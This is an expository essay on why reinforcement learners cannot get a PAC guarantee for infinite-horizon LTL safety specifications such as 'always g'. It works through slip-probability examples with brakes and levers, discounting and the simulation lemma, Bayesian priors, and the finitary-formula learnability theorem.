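# Learning to satisfy safety specifications that require certainty

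## Background: unknown environments, policies and "always" specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out how to act by trying actions and observing the results. The designer usually states the goal as a numerical reward. Where safety matters, some designers state it instead in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for properties of infinite runs. The simplest safety requirement in LTL is that a property hold at every step forever, such as a robot never leaving the room or a pole never falling. Such a requirement is hard to learn to satisfy because it covers an endless run, and the learner has only finitely many trials. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that for such requirements, no number of trials fixed in advance guarantees a near-optimal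 way of acting.

### The environment and the learner's access to it

The standard model of the learner's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP), or environment for short. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and fixed probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a robot is in a room with an open door onto a corridor. It can be at the bench, in the doorway, at the charging dock or in the corridor, and at each step it either waits or drives. Waiting leaves it where it is. Driving from the bench takes it to the doorway. Driving from the doorway takes it to the dock with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 a wheel catches and the robot rolls into the corridor, where it stays for good. Once at the dock, it stays there whatever it does. The bench, doorway and dock, which are all in the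 room, are the safe states. The probability 0.1 is a slip probability, q, which is the chance per step that an action that normally keeps the system safe leads out of the safe states.

If all these numbers are known, the problem is one of planning rather than learning. Classical algorithms can then compute the best behaviour directly, both for rewards, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, and for temporal logic. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call the computation for temporal logic reactive synthesis and describe its theory as well developed. The difficulty with "forever" therefore comes from not knowing the probabilities, rather than from the logic or the computation.

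*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual assumption that the learner knows the states, the actions and the starting state, and lacks only the transition probabilities. It learns about these through a simulator with two operations. A reset returns the system to its starting state. A step takes an action, draws the next state at random with the true probabilities and reports it. The simulator can be software or, as Alur and colleagues note, the physical robot itself, in which case a reset means that someone carries the robot back from the corridor. A learner that drives from the doorway a thousand times will see the corridor about a hundred times and can estimate q at about 0.1, but it never observes q directly.

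Many theorems assume the learner has more access than this. With a generative model, the learner can choose any state and action and receive a sample of the next state, without first steering the system there. Yang and colleagues treat reinforcement learning with resets as a special case of this access, so anything impossible with a generative model is also impossible with a resettable simulator.

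### Policies and satisfaction probability

A policy is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. Many good policies use only the current state, but the general definition allows memory because some tasks need it. For example, a robot that must visit the dock and then return to the bench has to act differently in the doorway between them depending on whether it has already visited the dock.

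A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over infinite runs, which are endless sequences of states and actions. Each run either satisfies a given specification or does not. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the chance that a run under that policy satisfies the specification. The learner tries to maximise it.

One example of a safety specification is that the robot must never leave the safe room. The policy "always drive" satisfies it with probability 0.9, because the only risk is the single passage through the doorway. The policy "always wait" satisfies it almost surely, that is, with probability exactly one, but gets nothing done. When standing still is safe, doing nothing often satisfies a safety requirement, so designers tend to pair such requirements with a task. If the robot must stay in the room and also reach the dock, waiting has probability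 zero of satisfying the specification, and the best achievable probability is 0.9.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) uses a set-up in which the learner first samples the environment and then outputs a policy, and only that final policy has to be good. The robot's visits to the corridor during sampling count as data. Keeping the robot safe while it learns is an additional requirement.

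### Why designers write logic instead of rewards

A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the learner maximises the expected total. That total could be infinite in an endless run, so researchers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Reward values are hard to choose. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warehouse robot that must move boxes without hitting anything. Its designer has to decide how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a delivery, and how often to give intermediate rewards. They attribute the difficulty to using rewards both to specify the task and to give hints that help the learner accomplish it. In logic, the task can be written as "eventually at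 the target, and always not at an obstacle".

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) raise a more serious objection in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, which is that the right reward values depend on probabilities the learner does not know. In their example, two routes lead to a goal worth +1. The first passes through a bad state for exactly one step. The second avoids that state, but with slip probability q the agent lands in another bad state and never gets out. The designer wants the agent to maximise the chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state, so the second route is right whenever q is below 1, because it succeeds with probability 1 − q and the first never does. Suppose each step in a bad state carries a penalty r, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. The first route incurs r once, while the second has probability q of incurring a discounted total of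 5r. With q = 0.1, the second route's expected penalty is 0.5r, and any r above 0.16 produces the right choice. With q = 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.5r, so raising r only makes the second route look worse compared with the first. No positive r works once q reaches 0.2.

Littman and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, and a reward that depended on the history could fix it by penalising only the first contact with a bad state. They also think rewards are an excellent way to control behaviour, and best suited to cases where every outcome has a value in one unit, such as money or time. But they object to using rewards as a task specification that should carry over from one environment to the next. Alur and colleagues add two practical arguments for logic. One can check a finished policy against the formula regardless of how the learner found it, and a learner given the formula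 from the start can exploit its structure.

### The temporal operators

LTL began as a language for verifying computer systems; Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977. A formula starts from simple statements that are true or false in each state, such as g for "the robot is in the safe room". It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators that refer to time:

- X g ("next") holds if g is true at the next step.
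- F g ("eventually") holds if g is true at some step, now or later.
- G g ("always") holds if g is true at every step from now on.
- h U g ("until") holds if g becomes true at some step and h is true at every step before that.

An always specification is a formula of the form G g.

Standard reinforcement learning test problems are easy to write with these operators. In cart-pole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole hinged on top of it, and Yang and colleagues write the task as G up. In mountain-car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the task is F goal. The operators can also be nested. Swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G up, meaning that from some moment on the pendulum is always up. G F up is weaker, since it only requires the pendulum to keep returning to the top, however often it falls.

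### Finite and infinite horizons

Some formulas can be decided after a fixed number of steps. The formula g ∧ X g, where ∧ means "and", depends only on the current step and the next. A specification is finitary, or has a finite horizon, if there is a number H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps either both satisfy it or both violate it. "Stay in the room for 100 steps" is finitary, though writing it in plain LTL takes a conjunction of 100 terms.

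Neither G g nor F g has such an H, so both have infinite horizons. A robot that has stayed in the room for a million steps may leave on the next one, so observation can refute G g at a definite moment but can never confirm it. One visit to the dock confirms F g, but no amount of waiting can refute it.

The benchmark version of cart-pole shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds. In *Cart Pole* from Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, the learner earns +1 for each step. The episode ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, if the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. A policy that always drops the pole at step 600 therefore earns the maximum reward, but its probability of satisfying G up is zero.

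### The PAC guarantee

Samples are random, so a learner may see a misleading set of them, and no method can guarantee the best policy every time. We can instead ask for a guarantee that is probably approximately correct (PAC). Leslie Valiant introduced this notion for learning in general in 1984, and others later extended it to MDPs.

A learning algorithm has a PAC guarantee for a specification if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, there is a number N such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it returns after N samples has a probability of satisfying the specification within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the specification and the numbers of states and actions, but the same N must work for every environment with those numbers of states and actions.

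The tolerance ε limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, and the failure probability δ limits how often learning can miss that target. If ε is 0.05 and the best policy for the robot's combined task succeeds with probability 0.9, then a policy that succeeds with probability 0.85 is acceptable. If δ is 0.01, then out of a hundred learners starting afresh with their own samples, on average at most one may end up with a policy worse than that. The guarantee compares the learned policy only with the best one available, so it does not by itself ensure safety. If even the best policy leaves the room half the time, a learner can meet the guarantee with a policy that does slightly worse.

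Most importantly, N is chosen before the environment. It may not depend on the transition probabilities, only on ε, δ, the specification and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues justify this by noting that these are the only quantities the learner has. Jothimurugan and colleagues observe similarly that a learner with such an N knows when it has sampled enough. If N depended on q, the learner would have to know q to tell whether it had finished estimating it.

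Definitions in the literature vary slightly. Alur and colleagues let the learner output a policy after every step and require that at most N of those policies miss the tolerance. Some authors require efficiency, meaning that N grows no faster than a polynomial in the quantities it depends on. Others, including Jothimurugan and colleagues, accept any finite N.

### Discounted reward meets the standard

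For discounted reward, PAC guarantees exist, with the expected discounted total in the place of the satisfaction probability. The sharpest result so far comes from Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. Their learner draws the same number of samples for every pair of state and action, estimates the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies, and then plans as if the estimates were true. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, it suffices to draw

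37² · log(16SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples for each of the SA pairs. No transition probability occurs in the formula. For learners that settle their sampling plan beforehand, Zurek and Chen also prove a matching lower bound, so only the constant leaves room for improvement.

For the robot, with four states and two actions, setting γ to 0.9 makes the largest possible total 10. Asking for a policy within 1 of the best, with 95 percent confidence, then gives a bound of about 86 million samples in all. This is a worst-case bound with a generous constant, and a real learner would probably need far fewer samples, but one can calculate it before taking any samples and without knowing anything about the door. Raising the confidence to 99.95 percent increases the bound by about 60 percent, and halving ε quadruples it.

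Discounting makes this possible because rewards far in the future barely affect the total. With γ = 0.9, two runs that agree for the first 22 steps differ in value by less than 1. Yang and colleagues cite the folklore that such objectives "effectively terminate", and formalize it by proving that any objective is PAC-learnable if, for each tolerance, some finite number of opening steps determines its value to within that tolerance. Finitary specifications meet this condition because the first H steps determine whether they are satisfied.

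Small errors in the estimated probabilities have only small effects for a related reason. By a result that Littman and colleagues call the Simulation Lemma, a close enough model of the environment yields a policy close to the best in the real one, and how close the model must be does not depend on the unknown probabilities. The bound grows as γ approaches 1 and later steps count for more. For a fixed ε, moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand. G g gives every step equal weight, however late it comes.

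## The two-action example: why nearly certain is not close to certain

Littman and colleagues used an environment with two actions and one good state, where g is true, to show why G g is hard to learn. Action 1 keeps the system in the good state with probability p₁ and otherwise takes it to a state where g is false. Action 2 works the same way with probability p₂. The task is to stay in the good state forever.

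Suppose the robot stands on a ramp and must set one of two brakes at each step. The brake either holds for that step or slips, and a single slip sends the robot off the ramp for good. The slip probabilities are q₁ = 1 − p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₂, and the learner knows everything except these two numbers.

In the earlier example, the robot went through the doorway once, so a slip probability of 0.1 lowered its satisfaction probability by 0.1. On the ramp, it risks slipping at every step.

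### From slip probability to satisfaction probability

A robot that always sets a brake with slip probability q is still on the ramp after t steps with probability (1 − q)^t. To satisfy G g it has to survive every t, so the satisfaction probability is the limit of this expression as t grows:

lim (1 − q)^t = 1 if q = 0, and 0 if q > 0.

| Slip probability q | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | Forever |
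|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.905 | 0.368 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | below 10⁻⁴³ | below 10⁻⁴³ | 0 |

If a brake slips with probability q = 1/1,000,000 at each step, half of all robots using it will still be on the ramp after about 693,000 steps. But the probability that it holds forever is 0, the same as for a brake that slips with probability 1/2 at each step. Reducing q delays the slip, but the probability of satisfying the specification stays at 0 until q reaches 0, when it jumps to 1.

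The same jump occurs in environments without ramps. Suppose the environment is finite, the policy uses only the current state, and every safe state has some path out of the safe states. If there are S states, then from any safe state the system leaves the safe states within S steps with probability at least some fixed c > 0. The chance of staying safe for kS steps is therefore at most (1 − c)^k, which goes to 0 as k grows. So a positive chance of permanent safety requires a core of safe states that the system can never leave. The robot in the doorway example had a satisfaction probability of 0.9 only because the dock was such a core.

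In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) proved a counterpart for systems with continuous states and random disturbances. They assume that the safe region is closed and bounded, that the system's update rule is continuous, and that the disturbances can fall anywhere in a known bounded set. Under those conditions, the system has a positive probability, however small, of staying in the safe region forever from some starting state if and only if the region contains a nonempty set from which no possible disturbance can push the system out.

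### Which action is near-optimal

There are four cases, depending on which brakes are perfect:

- If p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 1, both brakes hold forever and every policy has satisfaction probability 1.
- If p₁ = 1 and p₂ < 1, always setting brake 1 scores 1 and always setting brake 2 scores 0, so only brake 1 is near-optimal.
- If p₁ < 1 and p₂ = 1, the scores are reversed and only brake 2 is near-optimal.
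- If p₁ < 1 and p₂ < 1, every policy scores 0, so both brakes count as optimal.

In the last case, G g does not rank brake 1 above brake 2, even if brake 1 slips once in a million steps and brake 2 slips every other step. This is a little odd, since any engineer would choose brake 1.

Suppose only brake 1 is perfect, and the robot uses brake 2 at random about once in a thousand steps and brake 1 otherwise. It then slips with probability q₂/1,000 per step, and its satisfaction probability is still 0. The robot can, however, use brake 2 a limited number of times. If q₂ = 0.0001, using brake 2 for 500 steps and then switching permanently to brake 1 lowers the satisfaction probability by only about 0.05.

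A learner that cannot tell which brake is perfect hedges best by tossing a coin at the start to choose a brake and using that brake forever. This scores 1/2 whichever brake is perfect. Alur and colleagues proved, for a closely related pair of environments, that no policy can be within ε of the best in both if ε is below 1/2. Their proof covers policies that randomise or depend on the whole history.

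### What samples reveal

The learner can try each brake many times and count the slips. If a brake slips with probability q on each trial, the chance that it never slips in N trials is (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, this is about 0.905, so about nine times out of ten the faulty brake produces the same record as a perfect one. Yet the chance that the faulty brake holds for 10,000 steps is only about 0.37.

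This is the same formula as the one for survival, with trials in place of steps. A test as long as the robot's working life would therefore be quite informative, since a brake with a 63 percent chance of slipping during 10,000 steps of use has the same chance of slipping during 10,000 trials. But an endless run is longer than any test, so a brake can pass any test and still slip later. For any N, a brake with q = 0.05/N passes all N trials with probability about 0.95. If N is a million, that brake slips once in 20 million steps on average, and its satisfaction probability is 0.

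One slip proves that q is above 0, but a clean record of any length is compatible with both q = 0 and every sufficiently small positive q. A clean record does justify an upper bound on q, but a bound above 0 doesn't help here, because every positive q has the same satisfaction probability.

Once a brake slips, the learner also knows which one to choose. If brake 2 slips during testing, the learner should choose brake 1, because either brake 1 is perfect or both brakes are faulty and the choice makes no difference. The learner has to guess only when both records are clean. Testing until a brake slips could take a long time or never end. With one perfect brake and one with q = 0.0001, the first slip takes 10,000 trials of the faulty brake on average, and with two perfect brakes it never comes. While both records are clean, the learner cannot tell whether a slip is still to come.

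Littman and colleagues conclude that no finite bound on the number of trials is enough to distinguish p₁ = 1 from p₁ < 1. Alur, Bastani and colleagues, in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, make the same point by comparing two scenarios. In one, brake 1 is perfect and brake 2 has a small slip probability, and in the other the brakes are swapped. You need to know how small the slip probability is to choose a number of trials that will tell these scenarios apart with high probability.

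### Where the simulation lemma fails

Discounted reward does not have this problem, because the simulation lemma mentioned earlier applies to it. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, consider a true environment and a model of it with the same states, in which every transition probability and every expected reward is within α of its true value. They prove that if α is small enough, then every policy's discounted total in the model is within ε of its total in the true environment. It is enough for α to be at most a constant times

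(ε / (S·T·G))²,

where T is a number of steps called the horizon time and G is the largest total reward possible in T steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the horizon time is

T = (1/(1 − γ)) · log(1/(ε(1 − γ))).

For ε = 1, T is about 460 steps when γ = 0.99 and about 92,000 when γ = 0.9999.

The lemma compares the same policy in two environments, but a learner also needs to know how far its model's best policy can fall short of the truly best policy in reality. This adds at most another factor of two, as Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The truly best policy's value in the model is at most ε below its real value. The model's best policy has at least as high a value in the model, and its real value is at most ε below its value there. So in reality it falls short of the truly best policy by at most 2ε.

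The proof of the lemma first cuts every run off at step T, since discounting makes everything after that worth at most ε. It then sorts the transitions into rare ones, with probability at most β, and common ones. The chance of meeting any rare transition within T steps is at most βST, so the runs that contain one contribute little to the total. For a common transition, an error of α is a relative error of at most α/β, so the probability of a T-step run is off by a factor of at most (1 + α/β)^T. Kearns and Singh set β to the square root of α, which makes both errors small.

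On the ramp this argument fails at the cut-off, since G g gives late steps as much weight as early ones. Without a cut-off, the treatment of rare transitions fails as well. For small q the slip is a rare transition, so the proof would neglect the runs that contain one, which have little probability over T steps but probability 1 over an endless run. Increasing T doesn't solve this, because each doubling cuts the permitted error to a quarter or less. The permitted error shrinks to zero as T grows without limit, and no finite number of samples can guarantee an error of zero.

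One might hope that a cleverer proof would avoid this. Lobel and Parr's result rules that out. They found the smallest possible bound on the difference in discounted value, and the pair of environments that attains it is essentially one brake from the ramp. In one environment the system stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other it slips out of that state with a small probability at each step and earns nothing afterwards. Scaled so that a perfect brake is worth 1, the discounted value of a brake with slip probability q is

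(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

For q = 0.0001, this is 0.99 when γ = 0.99, about 0.5 when γ = 0.9999, and about 0.01 when γ = 0.999999. With γ fixed, the value goes to 1 as q goes to 0, so a nearly perfect brake is nearly as good as a perfect one. But the value goes to 0 as γ goes to 1 if q is fixed and positive. G g corresponds to taking γ to 1 first, for each q separately, so reducing q makes no difference unless it reaches 0.

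Discounting is equivalent to assuming that the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. If slips are much rarer than endings, the run will probably end before the brake slips. Without discounting, the run never ends, so even a very rare slip has time to happen.

### A small error that makes the best policy worthless

In the two-brake example, a learner with slightly wrong estimates may still choose correctly by luck. Suppose brake 1 is perfect and brake 2 has a slip probability of 0.1, but the model gives brake 1 a slip probability of 0.001. Both brakes then score 0 under the model, and the planner makes the right choice if it breaks the tie in favour of the brake that slips less.

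Alur and colleagues modify the example so that there is no tie. They call a specification robust if, for every true environment and every ε, all sufficiently accurate models lead to policies within ε of the best. The accuracy required may depend on the true environment, so this condition is weaker than what the simulation lemma provides. They show that safety specifications are not robust even in this sense.

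Their construction can also be put on the ramp. The robot can either hold its one brake or let go and roll. If it rolls, it either catches on a ledge, where it is safe forever, or goes off the ramp. In the true environment, the brake never slips and there is no ledge, so the best policy is to hold the brake, which has satisfaction probability 1. Now suppose the model is slightly wrong, so that the brake slips with a tiny probability q per step and a rolling robot catches on a ledge with probability q. In the model, holding the brake forever has satisfaction probability 0 and rolling at once has satisfaction probability q. The planner therefore rolls, even if q is one in a billion. In the true environment, rolling has satisfaction probability 0.

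A learner that estimates probabilities by plain frequencies avoids this mistake because it assigns probability 0 to anything it has never seen, but it can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the brake actually slips once in 10,000 steps and the ledge catches the robot nine times out of ten. After 1,000 trials the brake has probably never slipped, so the learner estimates a slip probability of 0 and the planner holds the brake forever. That policy scores 0, while rolling would have scored 0.9.

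Alur and colleagues point out that, in the same example, long-run average reward is not robust to small errors either. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for each safe step, its long-run average is 1 with a perfect brake and 0 with a slipping brake.

Knowing which transitions have nonzero probability would help the learner avoid these mistakes. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proved that if two environments have the same transition graph, meaning the same transitions have nonzero probability, then their best achievable satisfaction probabilities converge as their transition probabilities do. The result covers a broad class of specifications, including all of LTL, in two-player games, of which MDPs are a special case. If the graphs differ, the satisfaction probability can change by 1 however small the difference in the transition probabilities,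 even when there are no actions to choose between. On the ramp, changing q from 0.1 to 0.0001 leaves the graph unchanged and the satisfaction probability at 0, but changing q from 0.0001 to 0 removes a transition from the graph.

Palasamudram and colleagues note that in an MDP, the set of states from which a specification can hold with probability 1 depends only on the transition graph. So the information the learner lacks about each brake is whether it can slip at all. Chatterjee thinks designers can often answer such questions, because they know which variables an action may change and lack only the probabilities. That seems reasonable for software, but it is harder to be sure that a worn brake on a wet ramp cannot slip.

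Littman and colleagues concluded from their example that LTL formulas are "too unforgiving to be used with any confidence" in learning, and they proposed geometric temporal logic, in which requirements expire at random times. I think that conclusion is too harsh to draw from the example alone, since a learner that knew the transition graph would have no trouble on the ramp.

### What a prior belief can add

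A Bayesian might object that the learner should not treat all values of q alike. The learner could start with a prior (a probability distribution over the possible values of q), update it after each trial, and then choose the brake with the higher expected satisfaction probability. If the learner always sets the same brake, this expectation is the probability it gives to q = 0, because the satisfaction probability is 1 when q = 0 and 0 otherwise.

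If the prior is spread evenly over all values between 0 and 1, this probability starts at 0 and stays there. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the problem back to Laplace, who used the even prior in 1774. After n clean trials, the even prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial is clean, and (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m trials all are. After 1,000 clean trials, the learner is 99.9 percent sure that the next one will be clean. The probability that all further trials are clean is one half for the next 1,001, 9 percent for the next 10,000, and zero for an endless run.

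Many scholars thought this contradicted common sense, since people do come to believe general laws. In 1932 J. B. S. Haldane proposed putting half of the prior probability on q = 0, meaning no exceptions, and spreading the other half evenly over the other possible values of q. After n clean trials, the probability of q = 0 is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.999 after 1,000 trials. A finite record therefore appears to make permanent safety nearly certain.

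Most of that certainty depends on Haldane's assumption. The n clean trials multiply the odds in favour of q = 0 by n + 1, so the result depends on the prior odds. If the learner had started with a probability of one in a million that q = 0, then 1,000 clean trials would have raised it only to about 0.001.

The multiplier depends on the prior too. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider priors that concentrate the imperfect cases near perfection, for which the multiplier is n/α + 1. A larger α means more concentration. With α = 10,000, faulty brakes slip with an average probability of about 0.0001. A thousand clean trials then multiply the odds by only 1.1, which raises a probability of one half to 0.52. Depending on the prior, the same 1,000 trials can leave the learner with a probability of 0, 0.001, 0.52 or 0.999 that the brake is perfect.

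If the brake really is perfect, enough trials would eventually overcome any prior that gives q = 0 positive weight. But the number needed depends on the prior, and a PAC guarantee has to hold in every environment, however improbable the prior makes it. Suppose the brake slips once in a million steps and the learner uses Haldane's prior. With probability 0.999, the learner's first 1,000 trials are all clean, and it then becomes 99.9 percent sure that the brake will hold forever, even though the true satisfaction probability is 0.

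Priors can still be reasonable. Augustus De Morgan pointed out in 1847 that such calculations count only the observed instances, and that other knowledge may justify more confidence. A designer who knows that the brake is a steel pin through the wheel has good reason to put weight on q = 0, but that reason comes from the design rather than the trials. A learner without such knowledge has no reason to treat the two brakes differently at the start, and it still has no reason to prefer either one after both complete the same number of trials without a slip.

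## The proofs that no fixed number of samples is enough

The two-brake example concerns one specification and one pair of environments. In 2021, two groups proved general results at about the same time. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee over all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of opening steps decides whether it holds. They published the theorem in 2022 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Alur and colleagues, who counted the learner's mistakes differently, proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for the class of safety specifications.

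The "if" half of the first theorem is less surprising, since a finitary formula can be converted into a reward that arrives after a fixed number of steps, and PAC algorithms for such rewards already existed. The "only if" half shows that no other LTL formulas are learnable. The finitary formulas form the smallest of the seven classes into which Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli had sorted LTL formulas. The unlearnable formulas include G g, F g, and both pendulum tasks, F G up and G F up.

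### Two environments that differ in one rare transition

The proof uses a pair of environments slightly different from the two brakes. Suppose the robot on the ramp has two levers and must pull one at each step. A pull usually does nothing, but with probability q it moves the robot. In environment A, lever 1 then drops the robot onto a ledge, where it is safe forever, and lever 2 tips it off the ramp for good. In environment B, the levers' effects are swapped. The learner knows all this except which environment it is in and the value of q. The specification is G g, where g is true on the ramp and on the ledge.

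So q is now the probability of an informative transition, which may be a lucky one. In both environments the best policy has satisfaction probability 1, because a robot that always pulls the right lever can only land on the ledge.

Yang and colleagues first prove that for any policy whatever, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments sum to exactly one. Every pull has the same chance q of moving the robot, whichever lever it is, so sooner or later some pull does move it. Call this the decisive pull. If it is a pull of lever 1, the robot is safe in A and lost in B, and if it is a pull of lever 2, the robot is lost in A and safe in B. Until then the robot has experienced only pulls without effect, which look the same in both environments, so the policy behaves the same way in both. The satisfaction probability in A is therefore the chance that the decisive pull is of lever 1, and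 in B it is the chance that the decisive pull is of lever 2:

V_A(π) + V_B(π) = 1,

where V_A(π) and V_B(π) are the satisfaction probabilities of the policy π. Here are some policies with q = 0.001:

| Policy | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull lever 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once and keep to that lever | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At each step, pull lever 1 with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
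| Pull lever 1 a thousand times, then lever 2 forever | 0.632 | 0.368 |

A policy that scores at least 1 − ε in one environment scores at most ε in the other, so if ε is below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both.

The result also covers policies that keep learning after deployment, because a policy may depend on the whole history. Further learning cannot correct an early mistake, since the first pull that gives the robot any information also determines whether it succeeds or fails.

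### The coin flip

The learner can collect N samples before it commits to a policy. If any sample shows a lever moving the robot, the learner can identify its environment and will choose correctly. The proof therefore considers only sets of N samples in which nothing moves.

Any particular record of this kind is equally likely in A and in B, since the environments differ only in where the rare transitions lead. This holds even if the sampling plan chooses each trial based on earlier results, because as long as the results agree, it chooses the same next trial in both environments. Given the same record, the learner outputs the same policy in both environments, and that policy is near-optimal in at most one of them.

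Let ζ_A be the probability that the learner outputs a near-optimal policy in A, given that it has seen no informative transition, and define ζ_B in the same way for B. Each record contributes to at most one of the two, so ζ_A + ζ_B ≤ 1. The smaller of them is therefore at most 1/2, so without an informative transition no learner can succeed with probability above 1/2 in both A and B. For example, a learner that always names lever 1 in this situation does well in A but always fails in B.

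### The lower bound on the number of samples

The chance that N samples contain no informative transition is at least (1 − q)^N. In the environment where the learner guesses worse, at least half of those cases end in failure. Its failure probability there is at least

½ · (1 − q)^N,

and a PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the bound of Yang and colleagues:

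N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − q).

For δ = 0.1 the numerator is about −1.609. If q is 0.001, the learner needs at least 1,609 samples, and if q is one in a million, it needs about 1.6 million. For small q the bound is close to ln(1/(2δ))/q, so making the informative transition ten times rarer multiplies the minimum number of samples by about ten. Requiring higher confidence raises the bound much less. At q = 0.001, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it only from 1,609 to 3,911.

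Yang and colleagues derive the bound by assuming, in the learner's favour, that a single informative transition is enough for it to succeed. This is true for the levers. A learner that pulls lever 1 a total of N times, and tosses a coin if nothing happens, fails with probability exactly ½(1 − q)^N. The bound therefore equals, up to rounding, the number of samples a learner needs in this pair of environments.

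Suppose the sample size depends only on the quantities a PAC guarantee allows. The lever environments have three states and two actions whatever q is, so with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 the sample size is the same for every q, say a million. If q is below about 1.6 in a million, the learner then fails more than 10 percent of the time in A or in B. Raising the sample size to a billion only lowers that threshold to about 1.6 in a billion.

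Allowing a larger error or a higher failure probability hardly helps. As q shrinks with N fixed, the failure probability in the worse environment approaches at least one half, so no δ below 1/2 is attainable. No sample size fixed in advance can guarantee even a policy within 0.49 of the best 51 percent of the time. At δ = 1/2 the bound drops to zero, as it should, since a coin flip succeeds half the time without any data.

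Yang and colleagues define learnability with a polynomial bound on N, but a faster-growing function would not work either, because the lower bound goes to infinity while every permitted argument of the function stays fixed. Jothimurugan and colleagues likewise note that the impossibility result holds for any function of the permitted quantities.

A better simulator would not help either, because Yang and colleagues prove their theorem for a learner with a generative model, which lets it sample any state and action at will. In the lever environments, trials on the ledge or off the ramp are useless because both environments behave identically there. The only useful trials are pulls on the ramp, and the bound already covers a learner that uses all N samples on those. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on a pair like this one and found that the algorithms needed more samples as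 q shrank.

The proof depends on the robot having to stay safe forever. If it only had to stay safe for 100 steps, even the wrong lever would make it fall with probability at most 100q. For tiny q, both levers would then be near-optimal in both environments, and the learner would lose little by guessing wrong.

### From one formula to every infinite-horizon formula

The levers settle the matter for G g, and also for F g if g is true only on the ledge. To cover every other infinite-horizon formula, Yang and colleagues look for a pattern that lets them rebuild the same trap. They treat a run as a word, that is, the sequence of simple statements that are true at each step. Take a word that begins with a finite part a and then repeats a finite part b forever, and suppose the formula accepts it. The word is uncommittable if there are finite parts c and d such that the formula rejects

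a, then b repeated i times, then c, then d forever

for every i. However many rounds of b have gone by, a detour can still spoil the run, so no number of rounds commits it to success. A rejected word is uncommittable in the mirror-image case, where a detour after any number of rounds makes the formula accept.

For G g, let b be a single step at which g is true and d a step at which g is false, and leave a and c empty. The formula accepts the word in which g is true forever, but rejects every word in which g is true for i steps and false from then on, however large i is. The accepted word is therefore uncommittable. The roles are reversed for F g, which rejects the word in which g is false forever but accepts any word in which g is false for i steps and then true. The pendulum task F G up accepts the run in which the pendulum is up forever and rejects any run in which it is up for i steps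 and down from then on.

Finitary formulas have no such words. If the first H steps determine whether the formula holds, then a detour taken after the rounds of b have filled those steps cannot change the result.

From an uncommittable accepted word, Yang and colleagues build a pair of environments as follows:

1. A chain of states spells out a and then b, one state per step. Both actions simply move the system along the chain.
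2. At the end of b, either action returns the system to the start of b with probability 1 − q.
3. With probability q, one action leads instead to a loop that spells b forever. The other leads to a chain that spells c, followed by a loop that spells d forever.
4. The twin environment is the same except that the two actions in step 3 change places.

A run that enters the loop of b's produces the accepted word. A run that goes the other way produces a rejected word, however many rounds it made first, because the definition requires this "for every i". So the formula holds if and only if the decisive action was the right one, and the argument about the levers applies with the same bound. For G g, the construction gives the lever environments themselves, with one state on the ramp, a safe loop for the ledge and an unsafe loop for the ground below. For an uncommittable rejected word, the construction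 swaps the labels of the two final regions.

The size of these environments depends on the formula, through the lengths of a, b, c and d, but not on q. This matters because N may depend on the number of states. If rarer transitions had required larger environments, a sample size that grew with the number of states might have been enough.

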